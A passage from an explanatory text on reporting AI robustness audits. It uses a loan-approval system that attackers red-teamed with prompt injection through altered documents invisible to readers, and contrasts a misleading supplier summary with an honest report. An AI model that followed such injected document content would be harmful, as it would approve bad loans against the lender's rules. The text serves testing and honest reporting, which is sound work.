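
The 791 measures concern ethical principles such as fairness, privacy and transparency, not robustness tests. Transparency, the category closest to explainability, has 167 measures, of which 113 target the model or its output and 54 target the user's interaction with the output. Rismani and colleagues also found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to harm that users experienced, which is more relevant to a system tester than these counts.

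### A report that someone else can judge

The 57.3% figure is an example of how easily people can repeat a result without saying what it covers. The lender needs to report its result in enough detail for a bank supervisor, a customer or a rival tester to judge its scope.

Owotogbe and colleagues require the scope of an audit to define the claim, the system boundary, the kinds of disturbance and failure, the conditions of use, the assumptions and the justified exclusions. They also require the audit to specify the auditor's access. Besides black-box or white-box access to the model, this can include "outside-the-box" access to documents, code and the developer's own test results.

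The practitioners agreed or strongly agreed with the requirements in 81.2% of 5,504 ratings, and 41 of the 43 requirements met the researchers' threshold for strong support. But only 143 of the 1,720 people invited responded, and they may be unusually interested in audits. Some requirements, such as "the scope should define the claim", are also hard to disagree with.

Their approval doesn't show that audits built on these requirements work, and Owotogbe and colleagues say nobody has yet evaluated this in real audits. Researchers could test this directly by giving several audit teams the same system with planted faults, having only some teams follow the requirements, and comparing how many faults each team finds.

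For the loan system, the report would contain at least the following:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Exact claim | The rate of wrongful approvals; the pass criterion and the date on which the lender set it |
| System boundary and version | Everything from the upload page to the officer's decision; the version of each model, prompt, filter, rule and staff instruction |
| Access | The policy rules and a copy of the language model, but not the scoring model's parameters |
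| Threat model | An applicant who changes nothing that a person can read and has ten submissions per application |
| Effort spent | The number and experience of the attackers, their two weeks of practice, and the number of queries and submissions |
| Results | Successes and trials with intervals, earlier failed tests, honest applications, and false explanations |
| Simulated parts | The credit agency and the employers' telephone lines |
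| Not tested | Falsified payslips, bribed staff, manipulated training data, and the officers' assistant |

The effort spent on an attack matters most when the attack fails. Two months of failed attempts is much stronger evidence of robustness than one afternoon of them, but both would look the same in a table of results. The simulated parts of a test matter because the real ones might behave differently. For example, an officer may be quicker to phone a test number than to phone a busy employer.

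### Two wordings of the same result

A supplier could describe the lender's test like this:

> In extensive adversarial testing, the AI system resisted 98.7% of prompt-injection attacks. It is robust and ready for use.

The percentage is correct, since 295 of the 299 campaigns failed. But the statement omits that the requirement allowed no approvals, so a reader could not tell that the system had failed to meet it. It also doesn't define an attack. If the supplier counted each of the roughly 2,990 submissions as an attack, it could claim 99.9% resistance with the same four approvals.

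A sound version is longer:

> The loan system, in the version of 1 September, failed its robustness test. Three attackers obtained approval for 4 of 299 randomly chosen applications that the policy rules refuse on unaltered documents (1.3%, 95% interval 0.4% to 3.4%). The lender's criterion, set before the test, allowed none. The attackers knew the policy rules, practised for two weeks on a copy of the language model, and could submit each application ten times with changes invisible to a reader. Loan officers made the final decisions without knowing which applications belonged to the test. Of 500 honest applications that satisfied the rules, 492 reached an officer (98.4%, interval 96.9% to 99.3%). This does not confirm the required 98%, because the interval extends below it. We simulated the credit agency and the employers' telephone lines. We did not test the officers' assistant, falsified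 documents or attacks by staff. More skilled attackers may succeed more often.

Results about explanations need the same care. The claim "Our letters are 82% accurate" could refer to the model's score, the policy rule or the whole decision. A clearer statement is that making the change stated in the letter removed the refusal in 164 of 200 replayed cases, all of them refusals by policy rules.

Few people will repeat a whole paragraph, so the tester should also write a one-sentence summary: "Attackers with ten tries per application got 4 of 299 bad loans approved, and the limit was zero."
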